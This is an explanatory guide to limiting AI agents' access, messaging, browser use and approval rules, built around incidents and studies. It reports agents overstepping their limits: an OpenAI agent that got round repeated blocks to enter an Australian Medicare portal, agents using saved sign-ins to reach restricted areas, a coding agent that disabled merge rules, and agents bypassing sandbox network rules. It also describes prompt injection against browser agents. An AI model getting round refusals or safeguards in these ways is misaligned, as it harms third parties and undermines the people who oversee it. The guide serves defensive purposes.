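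Two agents correctly rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and to have lost control of his accounts. However, they checked the claim by messaging the Discord account that the email described as stolen, and a thief in control of that account would have given the same answer as the real owner.

The agents were better at resisting requests that looked like attacks than ordinary-sounding requests from people with no right to make them. A filter for suspicious wording would therefore have missed much of what went wrong. The agents needed to know who was entitled to ask, which the text of a message can't establish.

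The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for single counterexamples and didn't record every failed attempt. The software was new and buggy, and the agents had far more freedom than a sensible company would allow. The study also didn't run the same tests on agents with narrower permissions, so it can't show how much any one restriction would have helped. The worst email disclosures came from agents running on Kimi K2.5, but the researchers didn't give both models the same tests, so this is little evidence of which is safer.

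### An unapproved answer at Meta

An agent can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. In 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information. Techzine reports that the answer was wrong and that the employee who asked the question followed it. This exposed large amounts of company and user data to staff who were not authorised to see it.

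The exposure lasted almost two hours, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta said that "no user data was mishandled" but gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

Meta also told The Verge, according to Futurism, that the agent only answered a question and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot. It's fair to say that the agent didn't change the systems itself, but it did post the answer without the engineer's approval. If it had only written a draft, the engineer would have had a chance to catch the mistake, but might still have missed it.

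### A fixed list of people who may give instructions

The company should keep a list of account identifiers whose messages the agent may treat as instructions. A program outside the model has to check each sender against the list, because the model may not follow a list that is only written in its instructions. In the Discord case, such a check would have blocked the false owner in the private channel as well.

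The list makes the agent less useful to everyone else. A colleague who covers for someone on holiday can't use it until an administrator adds them. An agent that serves customers can't have a short list, so for each customer it should see and change only what that customer is allowed to. The list also doesn't protect against instructions in the emails and documents that an approved person asks the agent to read.

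### Drafts in place of sending

If the agent only drafts messages, a person can check the recipient and contents before anything is sent. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that agents on five models disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks in a test by Cyberhaven, which sells data security products. Cyberhaven has a commercial interest in such a result, and simulated tasks may be harder than everyday ones, but the figure is too high to leave that check to the model.

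Mail services don't always offer a permission for drafts only. In Microsoft 365, the permission to create drafts doesn't let an app send emails, but does let it change and delete them. Gmail's permission for managing drafts also allows sending. A company can instead give the agent a tool that only saves drafts, provided the agent can't access the tool's credential.

Reviewing drafts takes time, and an agent that works overnight can't finish its job until someone arrives to approve its messages. People who review dozens of drafts a day also begin to skim them. Review therefore makes most sense for messages that go to outsiders, contain sensitive data or ask someone to act.

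### Limits on recipients and volume

Messages that nobody reviews need limits on where they can go and how many the agent can send. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenClaw sent more than 500 unwanted messages to random contacts after Chris Boyd, a software engineer, connected it to his iMessage account. A limit of ten messages an hour would have kept it to ten in the first hour, and a list of approved recipients would have blocked messages to anyone not on the list.

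A volume limit also stops agents from messaging each other indefinitely. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents that a researcher had told to reply to each other kept going for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, which costs little, but a faster exchange could have been expensive. An agent that ignores messages from other bots avoids most such loops.

These limits also block some legitimate work. An agent with a list of approved recipients can't answer a new customer, and one with a low hourly limit can't tell 300 customers about an outage. Someone has to be able to raise the limit for a particular job, but the agent must not be able to raise it itself.

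### Labels and separate accounts

With a visible label, readers can see that an agent wrote a message and check it before acting. Adding one takes almost no effort, though some customers may take the message less seriously. A label may also achieve little. In the Meta case, an employee followed the answer even though it was labeled as coming from a bot. A more useful label would state what nobody has checked and whom to ask. The program that sends the message should add the label, since the model may omit it.

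Giving the agent its own account keeps its messages separate from its owner's and makes it easier to limit what it can access. Agents that share connections can expose private information, as happened in October 2026. Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, asked a personal finance agent for a monthly report on his bank accounts. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* that the agent posted his balances and spending in his company's Slack, a workplace chat service.

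According to Heaton, Mac had told the agent to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team", but it used a company channel called "Exec-team". Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and all of them shared the same connections. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, adds that the agents ran on one cloud computer. A finance agent with its own account and no connection to Slack could not have made this mistake. Specifying the channel by its identifier instead of its name would also have prevented it.

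A separate account takes more work to run. It may need a licence, colleagues have to forward the messages the agent needs, and someone has to read the replies it receives. An assistant that manages a director's inbox can't work entirely from a separate account, so the company has to rely more on narrow permissions and drafts.

### The cost agent's rights in Teams

The cost agent has no email account, and in Teams it gets only part of each permission.

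| Permission | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Messages in the cost channel that mention the agent | Other messages in the channel, other channels, private chats |
| Take instructions | Questions about the cloud bill from the finance and cloud teams | Requests to change or delete anything; messages from guests and other bots |
| Send | One summary each Monday, and replies under a colleague's question | Posts elsewhere and private messages |

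The agent's Teams account could read everything in the channel, so the program between Teams and the model enforces these limits. It checks each sender's account ID against a list, sends messages only to the channel's ID, and stops after 30 replies a day. The engineer starts the clean-up task outside Teams, and the agent can't read or send messages during that task.

Because the agent ignores private chats, colleagues can see every question and correct a wrong answer. But the finance manager can't ask about a sensitive cost without the rest of the channel seeing it, so she can look up that bill herself instead.

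Nobody reviews a draft of the Monday summary before it is posted, because it reaches only a small group of people who are all allowed to see the bill, and waiting for a reviewer would delay it every week. A wrong summary could still lead someone to delete a disk by hand because the agent called it idle, much as the employee at Meta followed a bot's advice. The program therefore adds a line to every post: "Written by the cloud-cost agent. Nobody has checked this list. Ask the cloud team before deleting anything."

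## Letting an agent use a browser

The cost agent reaches Teams through a program that checks who is asking and limits where the agent can send replies. If the agent used a colleague's browser instead, it would bypass that program. The agent could then read every channel the colleague can read and open any other site where the colleague is signed in.

### What a saved sign-in gives an agent

After someone signs in, a website gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The site treats any request with that cookie as coming from that person, sometimes for weeks. An agent that uses the same browser profile (the browser's store of one user's cookies, passwords and history) sends the same cookies, so it can use the accounts that person is signed in to without needing a password.

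Many companies also use single sign-on, in which one sign-in gives access to email, payroll, expenses and customer records. An agent that can read the user's email may be able to get into still more accounts, because many other sites will send a password reset link to that mailbox.

Programs usually connect to a system through a programming interface, which accepts structured requests with a token. Programming interfaces and browsers differ in how far the owner can limit an agent's access.

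| | Programming interface | Signed-in browser |
|---|---|---|
| Systems the agent can reach | Those that accept the token | Every site where the user is signed in |
| What it can do there | What the token's scope permits | Nearly anything the user can do |
| How to allow only reading | Request a read-only scope, if there is one | Create a view-only user account, if the site has them |
| What the site's log shows | Often the name of the application | Usually only the user |
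| How to withdraw access | Revoke the token | End the user's session on each site |

A programming interface doesn't always restrict an agent to what it needs, as PocketOS found with its token, but a website built for people seldom has a setting that limits a session to reading. If the employee can pay invoices, the agent can too. If a strange payment appears, the company may be unable to tell which of them made it.

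An agent using a signed-in browser also has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. It reads web pages that contain text written by strangers, it can access private data through the saved sign-ins, and it can use almost any form to send data out or change something.

Companies use browser agents anyway, often for good reason. A supplier's ordering site may have no API, and an agent that clicks through its pages saves an employee an hour of copying data by hand.

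### The Australian health portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without authorisation. The public learned of it in September from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to research public spending on medicines online. On 18 June, the model was repeatedly blocked at a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, but it tried other routes and got in. Albanese said that it opened public and non-public files, and that Services Australia, which runs the portal, also found that it had written files to an internal server.

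OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that its models accessed government websites in unauthorised ways during internal training and evaluation, and apologises. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based largely on the Guardian's reporting, adds detail from OpenAI's email notifying the agency. The model sent commands through the part of the portal that anyone can use to request reports, and the server carried them out. It needed no private account or password. The post reports that four government systems were reached.

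The known harm is small. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the data were aggregated statistics, not individuals' medical data. He also said the system had not been compromised in any way, which is hard to reconcile with Albanese's account of files written to a server. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* reports that the agent also accessed credentials. That would matter more than the statistics, since credentials can give access to other systems.

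OpenAI noticed the access only in August, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). It told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the event, in an email to a public inbox. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers in October and that the company conceded it had botched its handling of the incident. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of the first disclosure inadequate. It recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia.

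The agent went wrong when it treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around. A program between the agent and the web could count refusals from each site and end the task after two or three, though this would also end some tasks where the site only had a temporary fault. Removing saved sign-ins would not have prevented the incident, because by OpenAI's account the agent used none. A list of allowed sites wouldn't have helped either if it included the portal, as it might well for research into medicine spending.

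The case also shows that an agent with web access can harm third parties. The government sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and a company whose agent breaks into someone else's website should expect the same question.

### The replication with a saved sign-in

Wang and colleagues rebuilt the case offline, using a statistics portal with a restricted area and a browser with a saved sign-in. The task did not require the agent to enter the restricted area. The five models they tested used the saved sign-in to enter it in 14 of 15 sessions, but in none of the 30 control sessions.

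The only session without harm was with GPT-5.6-luna, and the other four models entered the restricted area every time. GPT-5.6-luna entered it in 21 of 30 further sessions, and in none of 60 further control sessions.

This is good evidence that agents will use a sign-in they happen to find, but poor evidence about what happened in Australia, where the model apparently got in without an account. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they reconstruct the mechanism when a report gives none, and that a replication that departs from the report can misstate the harm. The invented mechanism matters more for most companies, because few office agents will find a flaw in a government server, but many will work in a browser where somebody is still signed in.

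The team also tried a defence that blocked the filling of saved passwords on any site the user had not named. They then offered the agent a button that reused an existing logged-in session, so it needed no password. GPT-5.6-luna pressed the button in one of three runs. An agent can therefore still get into an account when password filling is blocked, unless the browser starts with no logged-in sessions.

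### Published weaknesses in browser agents

Of the 199 incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, 17 involved browser agents. Prompt injection caused 12 of these, unchecked authority caused 3, and agents that went beyond their task caused 2. Prompt injection caused a much smaller share of the incidents involving coding agents, 27 of 67. The difference partly reflects what researchers choose to test, but a browser agent also reads far more text written by strangers than an agent working on a company's own code does.

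Comet, a browser made by the search company Perplexity with a built-in agent, is one of the best-known targets. In 2026 the security company Zenity disclosed PleaseFix, a weakness that let outsiders hijack Comet's agent without the user clicking on anything. When Wang and colleagues replicated attacks against the older GPT-4.1-mini, the Comet attack was one of five that succeeded in at least 5 of 10 sessions each. The control sessions showed no harm.

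Newer models did better but were not immune. The team retried eight published attacks, and between zero and four worked, depending on the model. A company that buys an AI browser should therefore find out which model it runs and whether the vendor can switch models without telling customers.

An outsider can also deceive an agent without giving it instructions. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a browser agent bought something from a look-alike shop. A filter for injected commands would be unlikely to flag such a page, because it contains the usual content of a shop.

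### Why developers' test rates aren't comparable

AI developers test how often prompt injections succeed and publish success rates in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. These rates can measure quite different things, although buyers tend to compare them directly.

One difference is the number of attempts. Suppose one developer reports that 1% of single attempts succeed, and another that 20% of attacks succeed when the attacker may try 100 times. The second figure looks far worse. If attempts were independent, however, the first product would fail within 100 attempts with a probability of

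1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

so the second product would be the safer one. A rate means little without the number of tries behind it.

Test results also depend on whether the developer tested the bare model or the finished browser with its filters and site blocks switched on. The result with these safeguards on applies only to customers who use that product with those settings. A company that connects the same model to its own browser should look at the rate without the safeguards.

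A test can also count attacks that never reached the model. In Wang and colleagues' twelve replications of published attacks, the injected text reached the model in only 108 of 166 logged sessions. If a developer counts sessions like the other 58 as successful resistance, its attack success rate looks lower. Developers also write their own attacks, and one set may be harder than another.

Running several models through the same test avoids most of these problems. In Wang and colleagues' prompt injection replications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 0% of sessions, GPT-5.6-luna in 7%, GPT-5.6-sol in 9%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 22% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 28%. These figures cover many kinds of agent besides browser agents, and all the models worked from text, so they may not hold for agents that work from screenshots and click on screen positions.

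### Consumer agents and connected accounts

Consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse act through accounts that the user connects. If the user connects an account by approving a consent screen, the service normally gives the agent a token with a list of permissions, which the user can revoke later without changing a password. If the user instead signs in through the agent's own browser, the agent gets the whole session, which has all the problems of a saved sign-in.

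The consent screen is therefore worth reading closely. It should list permission to read separately from permission to send, since a user who wants a summary of the day's calendar has no reason to let the agent send email. Connections also stay active after the task is done, and the user's other agents may share them, as in the Slack leak of bank balances.

A confirmation before a purchase should show the shop's actual web address, the total and the delivery address, because a general question such as "Shall I go ahead?" gives the user nothing to check. The confirmation is more reliable if the product's software always stops at a payment than if the model decides when to ask, because the model can misjudge the situation. A prepaid card with a small balance limits the loss in either case.

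The stricter consent setting that Heaton recommends for Microsoft 365 also helps when an employee tries to connect a work mailbox to a personal agent.

### Setting up a browser for an agent

The most useful step is to give the agent its own browser profile with no saved sign-ins, passwords or payment cards. The agent can then read public pages but has no account to misuse. A second window in the employee's usual profile isn't enough, because it shares the same cookies. If a task requires an account, the company should create one for the agent, with view-only rights where the site offers them. It should sign the agent in to that site only and end the session when the task is done.

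A list of allowed sites limits where the agent can go. The browser's management settings or the network should enforce the list, not the agent's instructions. Listing what is forbidden works less well. In another of Wang and colleagues' replications, a check blocked the paths that a parks website had marked as off limits to automated programs, but GPT-5.6-luna fetched data from an unmarked path in all three sessions. A list of allowed sites reduces prompt injection but doesn't eliminate it, because a stranger's review or comment on an allowed site can still contain instructions aimed at the agent.

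Some products have a read-only mode, in which the agent can look at a page but can't click or type. This suits research and price comparisons, but an agent can do harm even when its task is only to look something up, as the Australian agent's was. Even in read-only mode, opening a web address can send data, and some links, such as those that approve a request, take effect as soon as the agent opens them.

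When the agent fills in forms, it should stop before any payment or submission so that a person can check the page. In Wang and colleagues' tests, most of the harm in control sessions came from two shopping replications, so agents sometimes bought the wrong thing even without the reported hazard. The surest way to enforce the stop is to give the agent no means of payment and have the person complete the purchase in their own browser.

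The browser should run on an isolated machine, usually a virtual one that the company resets after each task, so that a malicious download can't reach an employee's files or the internal network. Isolation doesn't protect accounts the agent is signed in to, and it can fail. Wang and colleagues cite a November 2026 test in which Perplexity told agents built on twelve models to attack its own sandbox, and several bypassed its network access rules. The list of allowed sites is safer on a separate system that the agent's machine can't change.

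These precautions make the browser slower to set up and less convenient, and some websites block automated visitors altogether. If a job recurs every week, asking the supplier for a programming interface or a scheduled export is often less work.

### The cost agent doesn't need a browser

AWS provides cost and storage details through its API, and Microsoft 365 does the same for SharePoint and Teams, so the company doesn't give the cost agent a browser. If the agent used the AWS website under an engineer's sign-in, it would have the engineer's rights, and the company's two separate roles would no longer limit it.

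The finance manager later asks for the report to also include the monthly charge from a monitoring supplier, which shows its bills only on its website. The supplier doesn't offer view-only access, so anyone who signs in to the account can also change the subscription. A member of the finance team therefore signs in once a month and posts the figure under the agent's summary, which takes about two minutes.

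## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

The cost agent writes its report without anyone confirming each step, but its clean-up task deletes production disks. An engineer has already chosen those disks, and AWS blocks the deletion of any others. The company still has to decide whether each deletion should wait for an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow an action before the agent takes it.

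Adding approval prompts can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that requires a person's approval five times with one that requires it hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is approving out of habit and may let a dangerous one through. The paper bases this on modelling, not tests on people, but experiments elsewhere also suggest it. A company should save its prompts for actions where a person's judgement matters most.

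### Sorting actions by three questions

The company can list the agent's actions from its tools and its log, and ask three questions about each:

1. Can someone undo it?
2. How much does it affect?
3. Does it reach people outside the company?

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important of its five criteria for automating an action, because people can then correct an error, though at some expense. An undo command alone doesn't guarantee full recovery. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions: someone recorded the earlier state completely, whoever is responsible for the action already has the right to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In the paper's tests, restoring an earlier copy of a file erased a colleague's later edits in all eight cases where there were any. The company should treat an action as reversible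 only if someone has tried the recovery and checked that it preserves later work.

The answer to the second question needs a numerical limit, such as 100 records or $500, because an agent may use the same tool to correct one customer's phone number as to overwrite the numbers of 50,000 customers.

The third question helps identify actions that look reversible but aren't. If an agent shares a folder with a supplier, someone can withdraw the link, but the supplier may already have read the files. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates drafting an email as fully reversible and contacting a customer as hard to reverse. Separate tools for drafting and sending make it possible to set different rules for each.

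An action can run without approval if someone can undo it, it stays under a limit on how many records, files or people it affects, and it doesn't reach outsiders. The program that carries out the agent's calls should refuse any action that exceeds the limit and that nobody can undo. Every other action needs a person's approval, including any that nobody has classified yet. The table applies these rules with a limit of 100.

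| Action | Can someone undo it? | How much does it affect? | Does it reach outsiders? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | Yes | One draft | No | Run freely |
| Correct a phone number, keeping the old one | Yes | One record | No | Run freely |
| Move shared files to a new folder | Yes | 5,000 files | No | Ask |
| Send a quote to a customer | No | One customer | Yes | Ask |
| Email every customer | No | 8,000 customers | Yes | Refuse |
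| Delete the customer database | Not the work since the last backup | All customers | Yes, they lose the service | Refuse |

A person can still carry out a refused action without the agent. Claude Code's automatic approval mode is similar. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the mode is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside system. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave the mode or run the command themselves.

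A refused action has to stay blocked when the agent tries another way to do it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after someone denies a request. In a case from the security company Pluto Security, a project's rules blocked a coding agent from merging a change, so it switched the rules off, merged the change and switched them back on. The refused actions should therefore include turning off a safeguard, even though that takes only a second to undo. The agent's credential should also lack permission for refused actions, and deletion protection can add a further safeguard for databases.

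Some actions have a safer substitute. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes that a system record a deletion instead of carrying it out, show what a change would do without applying it, or queue a draft for a person to review. The agent can then finish the rest of its job while the risky part waits. If an action can't wait for approval, such as the response to an attack spreading through a network, the company must either automate it or leave it to staff.

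Agents can usually read data safely without approval, but web requests can leak it. Waghmare and Sufi applied different approval rules to recorded agent sessions, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Asking before every change would have caught 18 of those actions. Also asking before most outside requests once the agent had read data would have caught all 29, with only nine more prompts across 1,209 harmless sessions. All the extra catches came from treating web requests as a possible data leak, so the result provides little evidence about other attacks.

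MCP tools can carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", but these are an unreliable guide to which actions need approval. For 61 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi compared, relying on the labels would have changed whether a person was asked to approve an action. Their own ratings are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, he agreed with only 75. Much of the disagreement was about who could recover the data and whether outsiders might see it. Both depend on how a company has set up its systems, so the people who run those systems should decide which actions need approval.

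### How often people approve without looking

Asking for confirmation prevented all harm in Wang and colleagues' tests, but they used a simulated user, which can't tire of prompts as a person can. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that real users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

Both figures come from vendors and count prompts, most of which probably concerned harmless commands, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before it started work. People evidently read some requests, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous.

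An experiment gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was comparing its own product with human review, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Even so, 13.6% is a very low refusal rate for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

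Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed a third of the threats. Players also blocked many harmless commands, including, 45% of the time, a routine one for clearing old build files. About a third of the commands in the game were threats. Threats are easier to miss in an office, where they are rare and people don't expect them.

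Many people respond to constant prompts by turning them off. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues studied. *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) reports Pluto Security's data for September and October 2026, in which 94% of organisations with heavy agent use had at least one session with permission prompts off. Pluto defined heavy use as at least 1,000 sessions a month that reported a permission setting. With that many sessions, one developer who turns prompts off is enough to put an organisation in the 94%, so the figure doesn't show how many people work this way.

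Of the 74,037 findings that Pluto rated medium risk or higher, 55% were tool misuse, in which an agent used permitted tools in a way that put data or systems at risk. Under 1% were prompt injection that redirected the agent. These are a security vendor's risk findings, not confirmed losses, and its software may be better at detecting a reckless command than a well-hidden instruction. But prompt injection was also rare among the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues collected. If most trouble comes from agents misusing permitted tools, an approval rule triggered only by signs of an attack will miss it.

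Companies are also deliberately removing approval requirements. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% said their organisations now let AI take some actions that would have required a person's approval a year earlier. The survey comes from the security vendor Illumio, as *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports. Only 29% of respondents were comfortable with letting AI deploy code unsupervised, and 26% with letting it change access permissions unsupervised.

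Another survey, of 3,600 managers at large companies, found that 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). Most also wanted faster authorisation. A company can meet both aims if it asks people to approve fewer actions and makes each request easier to judge.

### The dropped production tables

Switching off approval prompts without narrowing an agent's access is risky. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had disabled approvals because the interruptions slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials that gave access to production databases, and two of the agents deleted production tables while helping to debug a problem.

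Both were scratch tables that a developer had created shortly before and meant to rebuild. The deletions were part of the authorised work, and the company lost no data. Its security team did not treat them as incidents.

Salomon and colleagues argue that the exposure was still a fault. The setup did not distinguish a scratch table from a critical one before the command ran, so a slightly different task could have destroyed customer data. A security team that examines only the two commands will find them harmless and close the case, while the agents keep the same access. Salomon and colleagues recommend recording the combination of settings as a vulnerability and keeping the record open until someone has changed the settings and tested the result.

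The developers saved time and nothing went wrong, but they saved most of that time by skipping prompts for routine commands, which they could also have done with read-only access to production. Salomon and colleagues suggest read-only access as the default, with temporary extra rights and a separate approval for commands that delete or restructure production tables. They warn against adding prompts everywhere, which they call "click-through theater".

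The authors work for Bluebear Security, a security company, and the underlying records are confidential, so the case can't show how common such setups are. Their argument doesn't depend on that, because anyone can check whether an agent with approvals disabled holds a production credential.

### What an approval prompt should show

An approval prompt often shows a command without explaining its effect. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports of file damage in which users had approved an action the prompt didn't explain. A request to run a setup script, for example, doesn't describe what the script does.

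A useful approval prompt includes the target, the environment and the consequence. "Delete database orders-2" is hard for a reviewer to judge, while "Delete the live orders database in production. 41,000 orders will be lost, and the last backup is from Sunday" gives them a reason to stop. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that vendors also show whether the user could recover from the action.

An action's consequences may depend on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

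The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
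| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts around the action's consequence seemed to help further, but with so few volunteers that difference could be due to chance. Although half the requests were unsafe, people shown the best prompt still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe ones, so approval can't make up for a credential that permits too much.

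A program should fill in the approval prompt from its own records, because the agent may misdescribe what it is about to do. The relevant facts should be in the prompt itself, because people can miss them when they are only nearby. In Wauters's game, the threat that players missed most often was a familiar-looking command that ran a harmful script. The script's contents appeared in the log just above the prompt, but 64.7% of players approved the command. Approval should apply only to the exact action shown, so that the program asks again if the agent changes the recipient or the file.

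### Who should approve

The approver needs to understand the system well enough to recognise a bad request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the approver should not benefit from the agent's output, and that employers should not reward approvers for volume. For example, a salesperson on commission is a poor judge of whether an agent's discount is too generous, and a support team with a target of closing 200 cases a day will approve replies quickly.

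These conditions can be hard to meet in a small company, where the only person who understands the database may also be the one in a hurry to finish the job. Having a second person approve an action is most worthwhile for the few that could do serious damage.

Approving an agent's action is different from being responsible for the agent. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, told Help Net Security that the business leader who approved the agent's use should be responsible for its results, and the head of security for its limits. Without this division, an engineer who approves one request may be held responsible for a decision someone else made months earlier.

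The approver should be able to edit an action as well as accept or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms from AWS and LangChain that let a person edit an action before it runs. If an agent has drafted a good email to the wrong customer, correcting the address is quicker than starting again. If nobody responds to the request, the action should not run.

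### Review by another model

Some products use a second model, instead of a person, to review actions. Claude Code's automatic mode, announced in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), allows safe kinds of action and sends the rest to a reviewing model. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous.

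In Anthropic's tests before the launch, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work has not necessarily agreed to let the agent erase the work's history.

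The August experiment also gave the testers' dangerous commands to the automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of them. Its performance did not fall in long sessions. This is good evidence that a model can replace a tired person clicking through routine prompts, though the evidence comes from the company that sells the model.

A reviewing model is less useful when the danger depends on information it doesn't have. For example, an engineer may remember that a disk holds the payroll system's only backup, but the model may have no access to that fact. The model also can't take responsibility for the decision. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

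Fixed rules can also reduce the number of actions a person has to review. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file came from and compares an action with the user's restrictions, without using a model. They tested it with two small models as agents, in 120 sessions each. The number of sessions that ended in a forbidden action fell from 52 to 6 with one agent and from 58 to 7 with the other, but the monitor also stopped four legitimate tasks with each. They suggest letting such a monitor decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a person, with a note of what is missing.

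### What two rules cost in a day

Suppose a sales assistant takes 200 actions a day. It reads 110 records, makes 50 small corrections that someone can undo, saves 25 drafts, sends 12 emails to customers and makes 3 changes that each affect more than 100 records. The time a reviewer needs is

minutes a day = prompts × seconds per decision ÷ 60

One rule is to require approval for every action except reading, which produces 90 prompts. Answering them all would take about 24 minutes with the short prompt from Hossain and colleagues' study (about 16 seconds each), or about 50 minutes with the prompt focused on the action's consequence (about 33 seconds each).

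Under the other rule, which applies the three questions, the corrections and drafts need no approval. That leaves 15 prompts for the emails and the large changes. Reviewing them takes only about 8 minutes, even at 33 seconds each.

These times are rough because they treat a median as an average and leave out the time lost when requests interrupt other work. But the number of prompts matters more than the minutes. Under the first rule, a bad email might be the eightieth request of the day, well past the point where Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. The second rule limits the reviewer to at most 15 requests a day.

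The saving depends on the company being able to undo the 75 changes that nobody reviews beforehand, so someone should check a sample of them each week. Task-scoped permissions can also add prompts if a person has to approve every extension, so the company should count those requests before choosing a rule.

### The cost agent's approval rule

The weekly report needs no approval. Deleting a disk needs a person's approval because nobody can restore the disk unless a copy exists, even though each deletion affects only one disk and nobody outside the organization.

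A second cloud engineer approves the deletions, because the engineer who wrote the list would be checking their own work. The finance manager can't approve them, since she wants a lower bill and may not know what a disk contains.

The engineer gets one prompt per disk, with no button to approve them all. A program outside the agent takes the details from AWS and shows the disk's name, the account and whether it is production, the size, the date of last use and whether another copy exists. If there is no copy, the program also shows the warning "Nobody can recover this data after deletion." At 33 seconds each, a full list of about two dozen disks takes around 13 minutes, which fits within the hour that the clean-up task lasts. Any disk that nobody has approved for deletion by the end of that hour is kept.

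The approver can't add disks to the list or override a "keep" label. If the company later starts backing up every disk before deletion and tests that it can restore the backups, it could let the agent delete a few small disks without approval.

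## Recording what the agent does and stopping it

Most agents do most of their work unwatched. An engineer sees each disk before the cost agent deletes it, but nobody watches the agent write its Monday report. If something goes wrong, the company has to find out which agent did it, what else that agent did and how to stop it. Many companies would struggle to do this. In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents claimed to know how AI systems access their data, but Zorz reports that only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

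### An inventory of agents

A company can't stop an agent it doesn't know about, so it needs a list of its agents. Each entry should give the person responsible, the systems the agent can reach, where it runs and how to turn it off. Agents that employees install themselves are the hardest to list. A coding assistant on a laptop usually works under the employee's own sign-in, so it adds no new account for anyone to notice.

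Agent 365 keeps such a list for Microsoft customers. *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (Microsoft, 2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May. The list shows where each agent was built, who owns it and which tools it uses. It can also import agents from other platforms, including Salesforce and Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building on AI models.

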